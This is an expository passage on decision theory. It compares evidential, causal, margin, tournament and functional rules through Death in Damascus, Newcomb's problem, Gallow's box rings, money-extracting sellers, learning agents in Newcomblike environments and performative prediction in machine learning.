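| Average value | Damascus | Babylon |
| Lowest value | Damascus | Aleppo |

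Each benchmark gives the wrong answer in at least one of them.

To handle these cases, Wedgwood excludes options that do not deserve to be taken seriously, dominated ones in particular, before calculating any benchmark. He rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives as a general principle, but he agrees that dominated options should neither win nor affect the result. Podgorski objects that an evidential theorist could exclude the same options and so take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He also thinks that people can ignore absurd options because a sound method would never select them, so a method that has to exclude them to avoid selecting them is not sound.

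Briggs replies more directly by making Babylon *nearly* dominated. Suppose the payoff for being in Babylon when Death predicts Babylon rises from −1 to −0.99999999999. Babylon is now the best option in that column by a tiny margin, so Wedgwood's requirement no longer excludes it, and it easily comes out best overall. A tiny change in one payoff has turned an option that was not worth considering into the only rational choice.

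### Why no overall score works

Podgorski proves that no cleverer formula will solve this problem. He calls an option's value from its own standpoint, V_X(X), its self-esteem. By his theorem, if a rule scores every option using the V-values and satisfies his version of independence, then how it ranks two options can depend only on their self-esteem.

The proof uses one table, in which different letters may stand for any numbers:

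| | Standpoint of A | Standpoint of B | Standpoint of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | q | p |
| B | r | s | t |
| C | p | u | p |

By independence, the comparison of A with C depends only on the four entries for these two options. All four are p, so A and C must have equal scores and therefore compare with B in the same way. But the comparison of A with B uses p, s, r and q, while that of C with B uses p, s, t and u. Since r, q, t and u can be any numbers, neither comparison can depend on them. They can depend only on p and s, which are V_A(A) and V_B(B).

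An option's self-esteem is also its evidential value. The theorem still allows some silly rules, such as one that ranks all options equal. We can exclude these by requiring that A rank above B if both of A's values, p and q, are higher than both of B's, r and s. If p is greater than s, we can set q equal to p and r equal to s. Both of A's values are then higher than both of B's, so A must rank above B. Since q and r make no difference to the ranking, A must rank above B whenever p is greater than s, which is the evidential ranking.

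Newcomb's problem shows the proof at work. In thousands of dollars, add an invented third option to the two usual ones:

| | Standpoint of one box | Standpoint of both boxes | Standpoint of third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| Third option | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

The third option ties with taking one box, because all four of their values are 1,000. It beats taking both boxes by 1,000 to 0 on the probabilities that hold if you choose it, and by 2 to 1 on those that hold if you take both boxes. If every option has an overall score, taking one box must score higher than taking both, and by independence this must also be true in the original problem. Anyone who wants to take both boxes has to give up either independence or the idea of an overall score.

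Briggs had already proved a related result by treating decisions as elections in which the options are both the candidates and the voters. As Podgorski restates it, no overall score can meet both of two conditions. The first is that A must score higher than B if A is at least as good from every standpoint and better from some. The second is that the comparison of A with B must depend only on the standpoints of A and B. The second condition is a little weaker than Podgorski's independence, because it lets C's values from those two standpoints matter. The sum rule meets only the first condition, while the benchmark and evidential rules meet only the second.

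A case by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden is enough to prove Briggs's result. A perfectly reliable demon has predicted which of three crates the decider will choose and filled them accordingly:

| | Demon predicts A | Demon predicts B | Demon predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B is better than A in the first column and equal elsewhere, so B must score higher than A. When we compare C with B, the column for A's standpoint is irrelevant, so we can replace it with zeros. C is then better than B in one column and equal in the others, so C must score higher than B. By the same reasoning, we can replace the middle column with zeros when we compare A with C, so A must score higher than C. No three scores can satisfy all these requirements.

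### Choosing by tournament

Podgorski's own theory doesn't give options overall scores. It compares them in pairs, using the margin rule to decide which option wins. The results form a *defeat graph*, with an arrow from each winner to the option it defeated. To select winners from this graph, Podgorski uses the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options whose members each defeat every option outside the group. Only the options in the top cycle are permissible. If one option defeats all the rest, it is the only permissible choice.

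The case of the sadistic brother has a clear winner:

| Match | Margins | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo against Damascus | −900 and −1,100 | Aleppo |
| Aleppo against Babylon | 600 and −600 | Aleppo |
| Damascus against Babylon | 500 and −1,500 | Damascus |

Aleppo defeats both other cities, so the man should stay. He should also stay when Death's sister is on the road and when the family is in Babylon. The verdict is the same in the near-dominated version, because the change in payoff from −1 to −0.99999999999 is too small to alter the result of any match.

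The theory also lets the man pay for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. In the symmetric Damascus case, suppose the toss costs f. If he tosses the coin, tossing is worth 500 − f and going directly to either city would have been worth 500, so the coin's margin over each city is −f. If he stays in Aleppo, staying is worth 0 and tossing would have been worth 500 − f, so staying's margin over the coin is f − 500. The coin defeats both cities if −f > f − 500, which means it must cost less than 250, half the limit under the evidential rule.

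The three crates have no such winner. Between A and B the margins are −1 and 0, so B defeats A. Between B and C they are −1 and 0, so C defeats B. Between C and A they are 0 and 1,000, so A defeats C. No smaller group defeats everything outside it, so all three options are permissible. Hare and Hedden use the case against causal decision theory, arguing that a causal theorist has to choose C, the only ratifiable option, even though it will almost certainly be empty. The evidential rule recommends A. Podgorski finds it reasonable to pick any of them.

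This answer violates Gallow's version of independence. When A and B are the only options, A is impermissible, since B is never worse and may be better, but adding C makes A permissible. In the table with the third Newcomb option, taking one box likewise becomes permissible. It loses to taking both boxes, but it ties with the third option, which beats taking both. Podgorski's theorem rules out this pattern only for rules that give every option an overall score.

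He argues that the violation is mild. Everyone accepts that a new option can make an old one impermissible by being better, and the tournament theory adds only that a new permissible option can make an old impermissible one permissible. Adding an *impermissible* option, such as Babylon, never changes which of the other options are permissible. A dominated option is permissible only if the option that dominates it is permissible too.

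The defeat graph, however, leaves out the margins. A beats C by 1,000 and loses to B by only 1, but the graph shows just one win and one loss. It seems strange to use the margins to settle each match and then ignore them when choosing among the winners. Podgorski presents the top cycle as only one possible method, and the least selective of those that theorists take seriously. But every method that uses only the graph will treat three options in a ring alike.

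Rings cannot arise if the choice gives no evidence about anything the decider cannot influence. V_X(Y) then equals EU(Y) from every standpoint, so X defeats Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y), and the defeats follow the order of the expected utilities. For the AI developer who can release its model fully, release it to vetted users or withhold it, the options have values of −10, −2 and −5 from every standpoint. Vetted release wins under the sum, benchmark and tournament rules, as it does under the evidential and causal ones.

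### A ring that costs money

The three crates might seem to be a problem only for people who accept the margin rule. Gallow describes a ring that also affects ordinary causal theorists. A decider may take one of three boxes. A predictor has put $100 in one of them and a bill for $100 in another, depending on the prediction:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
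| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

The prediction is right with probability 0.8 whichever box she takes, and each of the two possible errors has probability 0.1. Let a, b and c be her probabilities of taking each box. The causal values are

EU(A) = 70(c − b), EU(B) = 70(a − c), EU(C) = 70(b − a)

If C is removed, the predictor may still have predicted it, but she cannot take it, so c is 0 and b is 1 − a. A is then worth 70a − 70 and B is worth 70a. B is better by 70 whatever she expects to do, so the margin rule gives the same verdict as the ordinary causal rule. By the same calculation, C is better than B when A is missing, and A is better than C when B is missing. Any box that is permissible when all three are available would therefore be impermissible in one of the pairwise choices. The evidential rule avoids this cycle because it gives each box an expected value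 of 0.

If the predictor is right with probability r and its two possible errors are equally likely, the advantage within each pair is 50(3r − 1) dollars. This is positive for any predictor that does better than a random guess among the three boxes (r > 1/3).

Someone can exploit the ring to take her money. Suppose an assistant will fetch the box she names, and she asks for A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and says C is no longer available. Sticking with A is worth 70a − 70, while paying for B is worth 70a − 60, so a causal decider pays. She could have had B for free by asking for it at the start. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because whichever box she names, the assistant will offer the one that beats it. The boxes pay nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 each time.

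She will also pay to have the same boxes presented in a different order. If she has to accept or refuse A first, she knows that after refusing it she would choose C over B. Her choice is therefore between A and C, and she accepts A. If B comes first, she knows that after refusing it she would choose A over C, so she accepts B. Since B beats A by 70, she would give up $60 to have B come first. This breaks a principle that Gallow calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence. Roughly, if she may pass over an option when choosing among all three at once, she may also refuse it when it comes first, provided she will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

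Gallow accepts the causal verdict on each pair, but thinks the choice between A and B is not part of the choice among A, B and C in the way the principles require. He gives the example of a guest whose boss offers soda or beer. The guest takes soda to avoid looking like a drunkard, but takes beer if the boss also offers whiskey. This is not irrational, because the offer of whiskey changes the impression that taking soda or beer makes. Whiskey is therefore a relevant alternative, and the choice between soda and beer is not what Gallow calls a *subdecision* of the choice among all three.

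The three boxes need a different explanation, since adding C changes neither the payoffs of A and B nor the probabilities of the predictions given each choice. Gallow proposes that a smaller decision is not a subdecision of a larger one if the new options form a ring of pairwise preferences with the old ones. Adding C gives the decider a new reason to prefer A to B, because A beats C and C beats B. Under this restriction, neither principle applies to the three boxes, so the causal theorist violates neither.

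He considers a simpler restriction, which requires the decider to have the same probabilities for her own acts in both decisions. But when A and B are the only options, her probabilities for them add up to one, so they could stay the same after C is added only if she were certain not to take C. Independence would therefore almost never apply. Requiring the same probabilities for the states would avoid this problem, but she could then change which decision she faces merely by thinking about what to do.

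Gallow's restricted principle still has some force, and the ordinary causal rule can violate it. Suppose boxes F and F* each contain $50 if the predictor expected her to take F or F*, and box G contains $60 if the predictor expected her to take G. Otherwise the boxes are empty. The predictor is right with probability 0.8. If she thinks she is equally likely to take any of the three, F is worth $30 and G is worth $24. Without F*, if she thinks she is equally likely to take F or G, F is worth $25 and G is worth $30. Adding F*, a copy of F, has therefore made F permissible, although there is no ring. Under the margin rule, G ranks above F with or without the copy, by 38 to 28.

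The repair saves the principles, but the decider still loses her money. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can say that people who take both boxes end up poorer because the predictor gave them less. But here, someone who is indifferent between any two boxes would refuse the assistant's offers and do better in the same circumstances. Gallow replies that a decider who cannot bind her future self is like a group of people who each act rationally and together ruin a shared resource. This is a reasonable answer if the decider at each moment counts as a separate agent, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks that being rational includes carrying out a sensible plan.

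### Stable theories and the sure-thing principle

The rules that avoid decision instability have another drawback, even with two options. Savage's sure-thing principle lets a decider ignore any possibility in which her options are equally good. For example, two people betting on whether the world will end tonight need to consider only what happens if it doesn't, because no money will change hands if it does. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* uses a causal version. Suppose E does not depend causally on the choice between options A and B, and the two are equally rational given that E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B exactly when it is at least as rational given that E is true.

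He calls a theory *stable* if it ranks the options using only their value in each state and the probability of each state given each option, so the ranking doesn't depend on what the decider expects to do. The evidential rule is stable, and so is the margin rule when there are two options.

The margin rule and the evidential rule both break the sure-thing principle in a variation on the case of the man who is fond of Aleppo. Suppose Death may have cancelled all his appointments, in which case the man gets 500 in either city. The man cannot influence this, but the probability of a cancellation is one half given that he goes to Damascus and zero given that he stays. Using the probabilities given that he goes, staying is now worth 800 and going 250, so going has a margin of −550. Staying still has a margin of −900, so going is better under the margin rule. It is also better under the evidential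 rule, by 250 to 100. Yet under both rules staying is better if there is no cancellation, and the two cities are equally good if there is one. Under the ordinary causal rule, a cancellation has the same probability for both options, so the possibility of one makes no difference to the comparison.

Gallow proves that every stable theory has this problem if it meets two modest conditions. The first is that a person who is neither drawn to risk nor averse to it treats an expected amount like a sure one. The second is that it is never rational to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than every other. The example contains the main idea of the proof. Adding a possible cancellation can shrink either margin by any factor, but by the sure-thing principle it cannot change the verdict, so the size of the margins cannot matter. Whenever each option looks worse once one has chosen it, a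 stable theory that obeys the principle must therefore rank the options as tied, as in the symmetric Damascus case.

Suppose A and B tie in this way. If one chooses A, then A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If one chooses B, the values are reversed. Now add an event that has a probability of 0.1 whatever one does, and in which A pays 1 and B pays 0. A is better if the event happens and the options tie if it does not, so by the sure-thing principle A must be better overall. But each option still looks worse once one has chosen it, by 0.8 for A and by 1 for B, so they must also tie, which is a contradiction.

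A weaker principle applies only when A and B have exactly the same outcome if E is false. Stable theories cannot keep that either, if the decider may also delete from the menu any option that is certain to do worse than all the others. Gallow's proof uses three bets, A, B and C, each of which pays 1 in the state with its own letter and 0 otherwise:

| | Probability given A | Probability given B | Probability given C |
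|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| State B | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| State C | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The bets are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equal. Bets A and B both pay nothing in state C, so by the weaker principle they must still tie after state C is ruled out. But then bet C is certain to pay nothing, while the other two have positive expected values, so the decider may delete it. If she chooses A, A is worth 2/5 and B is worth 3/5. If she chooses B, A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 2/3. B is worth more in both cases, so A and B cannot tie.

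The ordinary causal rule obeys the sure-thing principle, but it does not let the decider delete hopeless options. Gallow's example has three doors and a perfect predictor. Door P always pays $100, and door X always costs $100. Door Q pays $101 if the prediction was X, and nothing otherwise. If the decider is more than about 99 per cent sure that she will choose X, the causal rule requires her to choose Q. If X is not available, the rule requires her to choose P.

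## Judging decision rules by how their followers fare

Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the sure-thing principle test whether a rule's recommendations are consistent with one another. Another test is how much money the rule's followers make. By that test, causal decision theory seems to fail in Newcomb's problem, which made the theory famous.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxers win an average of $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and anyone can calculate this before choosing. Evidential theorists therefore ask causal theorists, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, call this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory.

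Lewis replies that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million for them to take. The two groups faced different boxes. Suppose 100 people take one box and 100 take both:

| | The million is there | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99 people win $1,000,000 | 1 person wins $0 |
| Take both boxes | 1 person wins $1,001,000 | 99 people win $1,000 |

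In each column, two-boxers are $1,000 richer. One-boxers are still ahead by $979,000 on average, because they were 98 percentage points more likely to find the million. That advantage is worth $980,000, and they gave up $1,000 by taking only one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares this to a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists' better meals don't show that they are better at choosing.

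A causal theorist can still connect rationality with money. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people *create* in the long run, not how much they have. Two-boxers do better by that standard, because they add $1,000 to what was waiting for them and one-boxers leave that $1,000 behind.

Lewis nevertheless regards the argument as a standoff. Causal theorists say that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. Lewis shows that this can't happen on the evidential theory unless the riches come as a surprise. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers will nearly always find the million, which makes taking one box rational by those standards. If it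 is taking both, taking both becomes rational in the same way. The choices can't tie either, because he would then never leave a million, and taking both would be better by $1,000. The predictor's plan is therefore impossible. Each side can stay consistent, with evidential theorists treating foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality and causal theorists denying that they are.

Others have looked for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, claims to have found one in which evidential deciders end up poorer than causal ones. Ahmed answers in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidential deciders do at least as well in all of them. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* questions the appeal to opportunity itself. In a Frankfurt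 case, a person does something of her own accord, but someone else would have made her do it if she had been about to do anything else. The paper argues that anyone who agrees that this person had no opportunity to act otherwise cannot also excuse two-boxers for having had no opportunity to get the million.

Evidential deciders can also end up poor. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decider takes both, as she would after a free look into the second box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. Lewis's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a person can expect at the moment of choice, and by then she knows that the million isn't there. Before seeing the boxes, she would have paid to commit herself to taking only one.

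### Setting the theory that people follow

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. His causal model includes a variable D for the theory a person follows. He defines a theory's performance as E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if the policy-maker set D to d for everyone.

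For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let A be 1 if a person takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. Her winnings are xA + z(1 − Y), so

E(U(d)) = x · P(A(d) = 1) + z · [1 − P(Y(d) = 1)]

where A(d) and Y(d) are the choice and the prediction that would result from setting D to d. Causal deciders take both boxes. Evidential deciders take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which following the causal theory instead of the evidential one raises the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both. Causal deciders then win x − zΔ more on average, and their theory performs better if

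Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.001:

| Influence of the theory on the prediction (Δ) | Average lead of evidential deciders |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 1 (full) | $999,000 |

Gardner's readers found the same threshold for a different quantity. They compared how often one-boxers and two-boxers find an empty box, whereas Δ measures what would happen if people changed their theory. A predictor who used only age might be very accurate if older people happened to favour the causal theory. Teaching everyone the evidential theory would not change anyone's age, so Δ would be 0 and each former two-boxer would lose $1,000.

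An evidential theorist could object to that last comparison. Sjölander assumes that people have correct beliefs about the averages their theory uses, but for evidential deciders these are the population's averages before the policy. Somebody who knew about the policy would no longer treat her choice as a sign of what the predictor expected, and would take both boxes. He also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, which lets him extend the result to every theory that gives everybody the same advice.

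A theory that tells people to randomise might do slightly better. Suppose people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects them to do so with probability q(p). If q rises slowly at first and faster later, the best p is the one at which the slope of q equals x/z. For example, if q(p) = p², the best p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

Sjölander proposes *personal decision theory*, in which each person chooses the act that she expects would give her the most utility, rather than the act with the highest average utility for the population. If 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent would be better off not smoking, everyone should smoke under the causal theory as he defines it, while under the personal theory each person can do what suits her. He proves that no theory performs better than the personal theory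 if people's beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. This result is not surprising, because "correct" here means that each person knows exactly what would happen to her under each option. In Newcomb's problem the second condition fails whenever Δ is above zero, and the personal theory does exactly as well as the causal one.

The measure E(U(d)) is itself causal, since it measures the effects of promoting a theory. A causal theorist can therefore agree that the policy-maker should teach the evidential theory when Δ is above x/z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concedes that, before meeting the predictor, it may be rational for a person to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational. This leaves open what she should do once she is in front of the boxes.

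### Choosing the rule instead of the act

Functional decision theory does not make this separation between the best rule and the best act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), and Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). A decider who follows it treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on the procedure. If the predictor models how she decides, his prediction and her act both depend on the procedure.

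*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the three theories by adding variables to the causal graph for the mechanisms behind each event, including the rule that produces the decision. An evidential decider conditions on the act, a causal decider intervenes on the act, and a functional decider intervenes on the rule. In Newcomb's problem, setting the rule to "take one box" also changes the prediction, so a functional decider takes one box. For Fisher's smoker, setting the rule to "quit" does not change her genes, so a functional decider in her place keeps smoking. Functional decision theory therefore agrees with the evidential view about the boxes and with the causal view about smoking. It also recommends that the man who likes Aleppo stay there, because Death's appointment book depends on how he decides.

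The theory's supporters can also point to cases in which evidential deciders lose money. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI system that trades shares and assigns a probability of 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the system's source code learns whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay if she demanded, say, $100 million. She sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse, and she tells the system so.

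Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An evidential decider prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. But a system that pays will receive the demand whenever there is no scandal. Its average loss, in millions of dollars, is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

A system that refuses loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6. A functional decider refuses because paying does nothing to prevent the scandal and being willing to pay makes the demand more likely. A causal decider also refuses, so this case counts only against the evidential view. Functional decision theory differs from both rivals in the transparent-box case. A functional decider leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, and she usually sees the million because she would leave the $1,000.

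Schwarz's main objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that a choice isn't rational just because the people who make it end up richer. He thinks taking both boxes is still rational, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. The objection is more persuasive when the boxes are transparent. A one-boxer then sees both sums, knows her choice can't make either disappear, and still leaves $1,000 on the table. Her defence is that only people who would do this get to see the million. That is an excellent reason to be such a person, but a critic can accept it and still think the act wastes $1,000.

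The theory also needs an account of what depends on a decision procedure. A prediction made by running a copy of the decider's program depends on it, unlike one based on her age, but a psychologist's guess after a short interview is a less clear case. When the procedure affects the outcome only through the decider's own act, functional and causal deciders make the same choice. The theory therefore does not help with an ordinary decision about releasing a model, where misuse depends on who gets it.

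### A seller who profits from causal deciders

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that two-boxers made the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes an offer on which the causal decider loses money he could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

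Whichever box he buys contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so buying is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Evidential and functional deciders refuse the offer. A causal decider values each box using the probabilities he gave its contents before taking account of his own choice. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2, respectively. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

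Deliberating longer does not help, because the calculation holds for any probabilities he settles on. The margin rule does no better. If he buys a box, he expects to be $0.25 worse off than if he had bought nothing. If he buys nothing, and the seller's two possible errors are equally likely, each box contains money with probability 0.875, so he passes up an expected gain of $1.625. His margins are −0.25 for buying and −1.625 for refusing, so under the rule he should buy.

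The seller's predictions don't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal decider still expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of them, but he loses about 5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage that makes the expected loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he expects this to cost him $0.25, so he pays. He could have refused on both days and lost nothing. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses this case and one of Gallow's as a challenge to how causal theory handles sequences of choices. Gallow defends the causal decider who loses $60 over three boxes by comparing his earlier and later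 selves to separate members of a group. This defence might excuse the Monday payment, but it cannot excuse the original purchase, which involves only one decision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies on behalf of causal theorists. One is that someone who truly followed the causal rule would be unpredictable. They point out that people are not very good at being unpredictable. By October 2020 an online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict its choices perfectly. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer from the original offer, but the causal rule never strictly requires him to toss one, and the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. Without a coin, none of the three options is ratifiable, so requiring a ratifiable choice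 gives no answer.

Another reply is that people often have good reasons to see a choice differently at different times. A causal decider would pay to commit herself to one box before Newcomb's predictor observes her, but afterwards she wants both because she can no longer influence the prediction. No such change happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

A causal theorist could also change the theory so that the buyer should follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He then avoids paying to cancel, but still buys a box if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. The revised theory has odd consequences. Suppose somebody decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor observes her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under the revised theory, she should take one box because she would have committed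 herself to that on Thursday. If she had not had to decide about the peppermint, there would have been no earlier decision point, and she should take both.

Using a range of probabilities works better. A buyer who is unwilling to settle on one set of probabilities may consider both a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, both purchases have negative values and he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem the same rule recommends taking both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more on every set.

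Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It is at least harder to answer than the complaint about Newcomb's problem, because it compares buying with refusing while holding the contents of the boxes fixed. Refusing costs nothing whatever the boxes contain, and in the situations causal buyers actually face, they would have been $0.25 better off on average had they refused. But the offer does not settle the dispute about one-boxing, because a causal theorist who uses a range of probabilities can refuse it and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

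### What learning agents settle on

A decider might also have no theory and just repeat what has worked. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study software that learns this way when rewards depend on both the agent's action and its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, the careful days would probably go better. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut these cars off, making careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

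The agents in the study are *value-based*: they estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability π and the predictor knows π. Taking one box then earns 10π on average and taking both earns 10π + 5. Whatever π is, taking both earns 5 more. But the average reward of the whole policy is

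π · 10π + (1 − π) · (10π + 5) = 5 + 5π

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. An agent that keeps trying both actions will notice the extra 5 and shift towards taking both, lowering its average reward from 10 to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an agent's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if all its actions are best given that the agent follows it. The proof is that if another action were better under the final policy, the agent would eventually discover this and change its policy. An agent that stops experimenting can get stuck on taking one box, because it never learns what taking both would earn.

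Every setting in which rewards vary continuously with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but an agent may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward except for occasional experiments, so it can't settle on an even split. *Softmax* agents, which choose actions with higher estimates more often and gradually become less random, can. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which the reward is 5 instead of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 10 for escaping. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability π, the expected reward is 10 − 5π in Aleppo and 10π in Damascus. These are equal at π = 2/3, which is also the best policy. The agents reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

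The agents did not settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win was worth 1 and a loss −10, against an opponent who chose each move with the same probabilities as they did. Agents of the first kind kept switching their favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind ever settles in this game, but have not proved it.

These results are about what certain algorithms learn, so they don't show that ratifiable choices are rational. They also don't show that learning always favours the causal answer, because the outcome depends on what the agent assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents estimated the reward of whole policies and learned to choose the one with the highest evidential value, which in this Newcomb problem means taking one box. The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an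 agent whose overseer scores each action by calculating its expected utility. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

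## Performative prediction: when deploying a model changes the data

Software that learns from rewards can change those rewards by changing its policy, and predictive models can similarly change what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Drivers respond to traffic forecasts by taking other roads, and police respond to crime forecasts by going to places where their presence may deter crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions *performative* and extends the theory of machine learning to cover them.

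Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes, assumes, much as Savage does, that the choice being made doesn't change the probabilities. The training algorithm looks for the parameters θ, the numbers that define the model, with the lowest average *loss* on data from one fixed distribution. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. Performative prediction replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues interpret deployment as an intervention in Pearl's sense, since somebody sets the parameters and the data change as a result, so the dependence is causal. They also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution.

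A comparison now involves two models, one that produced the data and one that somebody evaluates on them. The *decoupled performative risk* keeps them apart:

DPR(θ, θ') = the average loss of θ' on data from D(θ)

When both are the same model, this is its performative risk, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A model θ is performatively stable if

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ') for every θ'

and performatively optimal if

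DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ', θ') for every θ'

DPR is a cross table with losses in place of values. A stable model has the lowest loss in the column that its own deployment produces, while an optimal model has the lowest loss on the diagonal.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If μ and ε are both 0.2, this works out as

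DPR(θ, θ') = 0.25 − 2θ'(0.2 + 0.2θ) + θ'²

A developer who trains on data from before any deployment gets θ = μ = 0.20. Once a model θ is in use, the best model for the resulting data is μ + εθ = 0.2 + 0.2θ. A stable model is the best model for the data that results from its own use, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

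| Loss of this model | On data from θ = 0.20 | On data from θ = 0.25 | On data from θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.20 (ordinary learning) | 0.1940 | 0.1900 | 0.1833 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1925 | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.2011 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss on the diagonal, but it is not the best model in its own column. Someone who deployed it and studied the new data would conclude that the 0.25 model was better, with a loss of 0.1792 compared to 0.1833. If they switched, the coin would change too, and their loss would rise to 0.1875.

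The optimal model does better because its more extreme forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. When X is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.833, which is too extreme, since the coin then lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time.

### Why retraining can settle down

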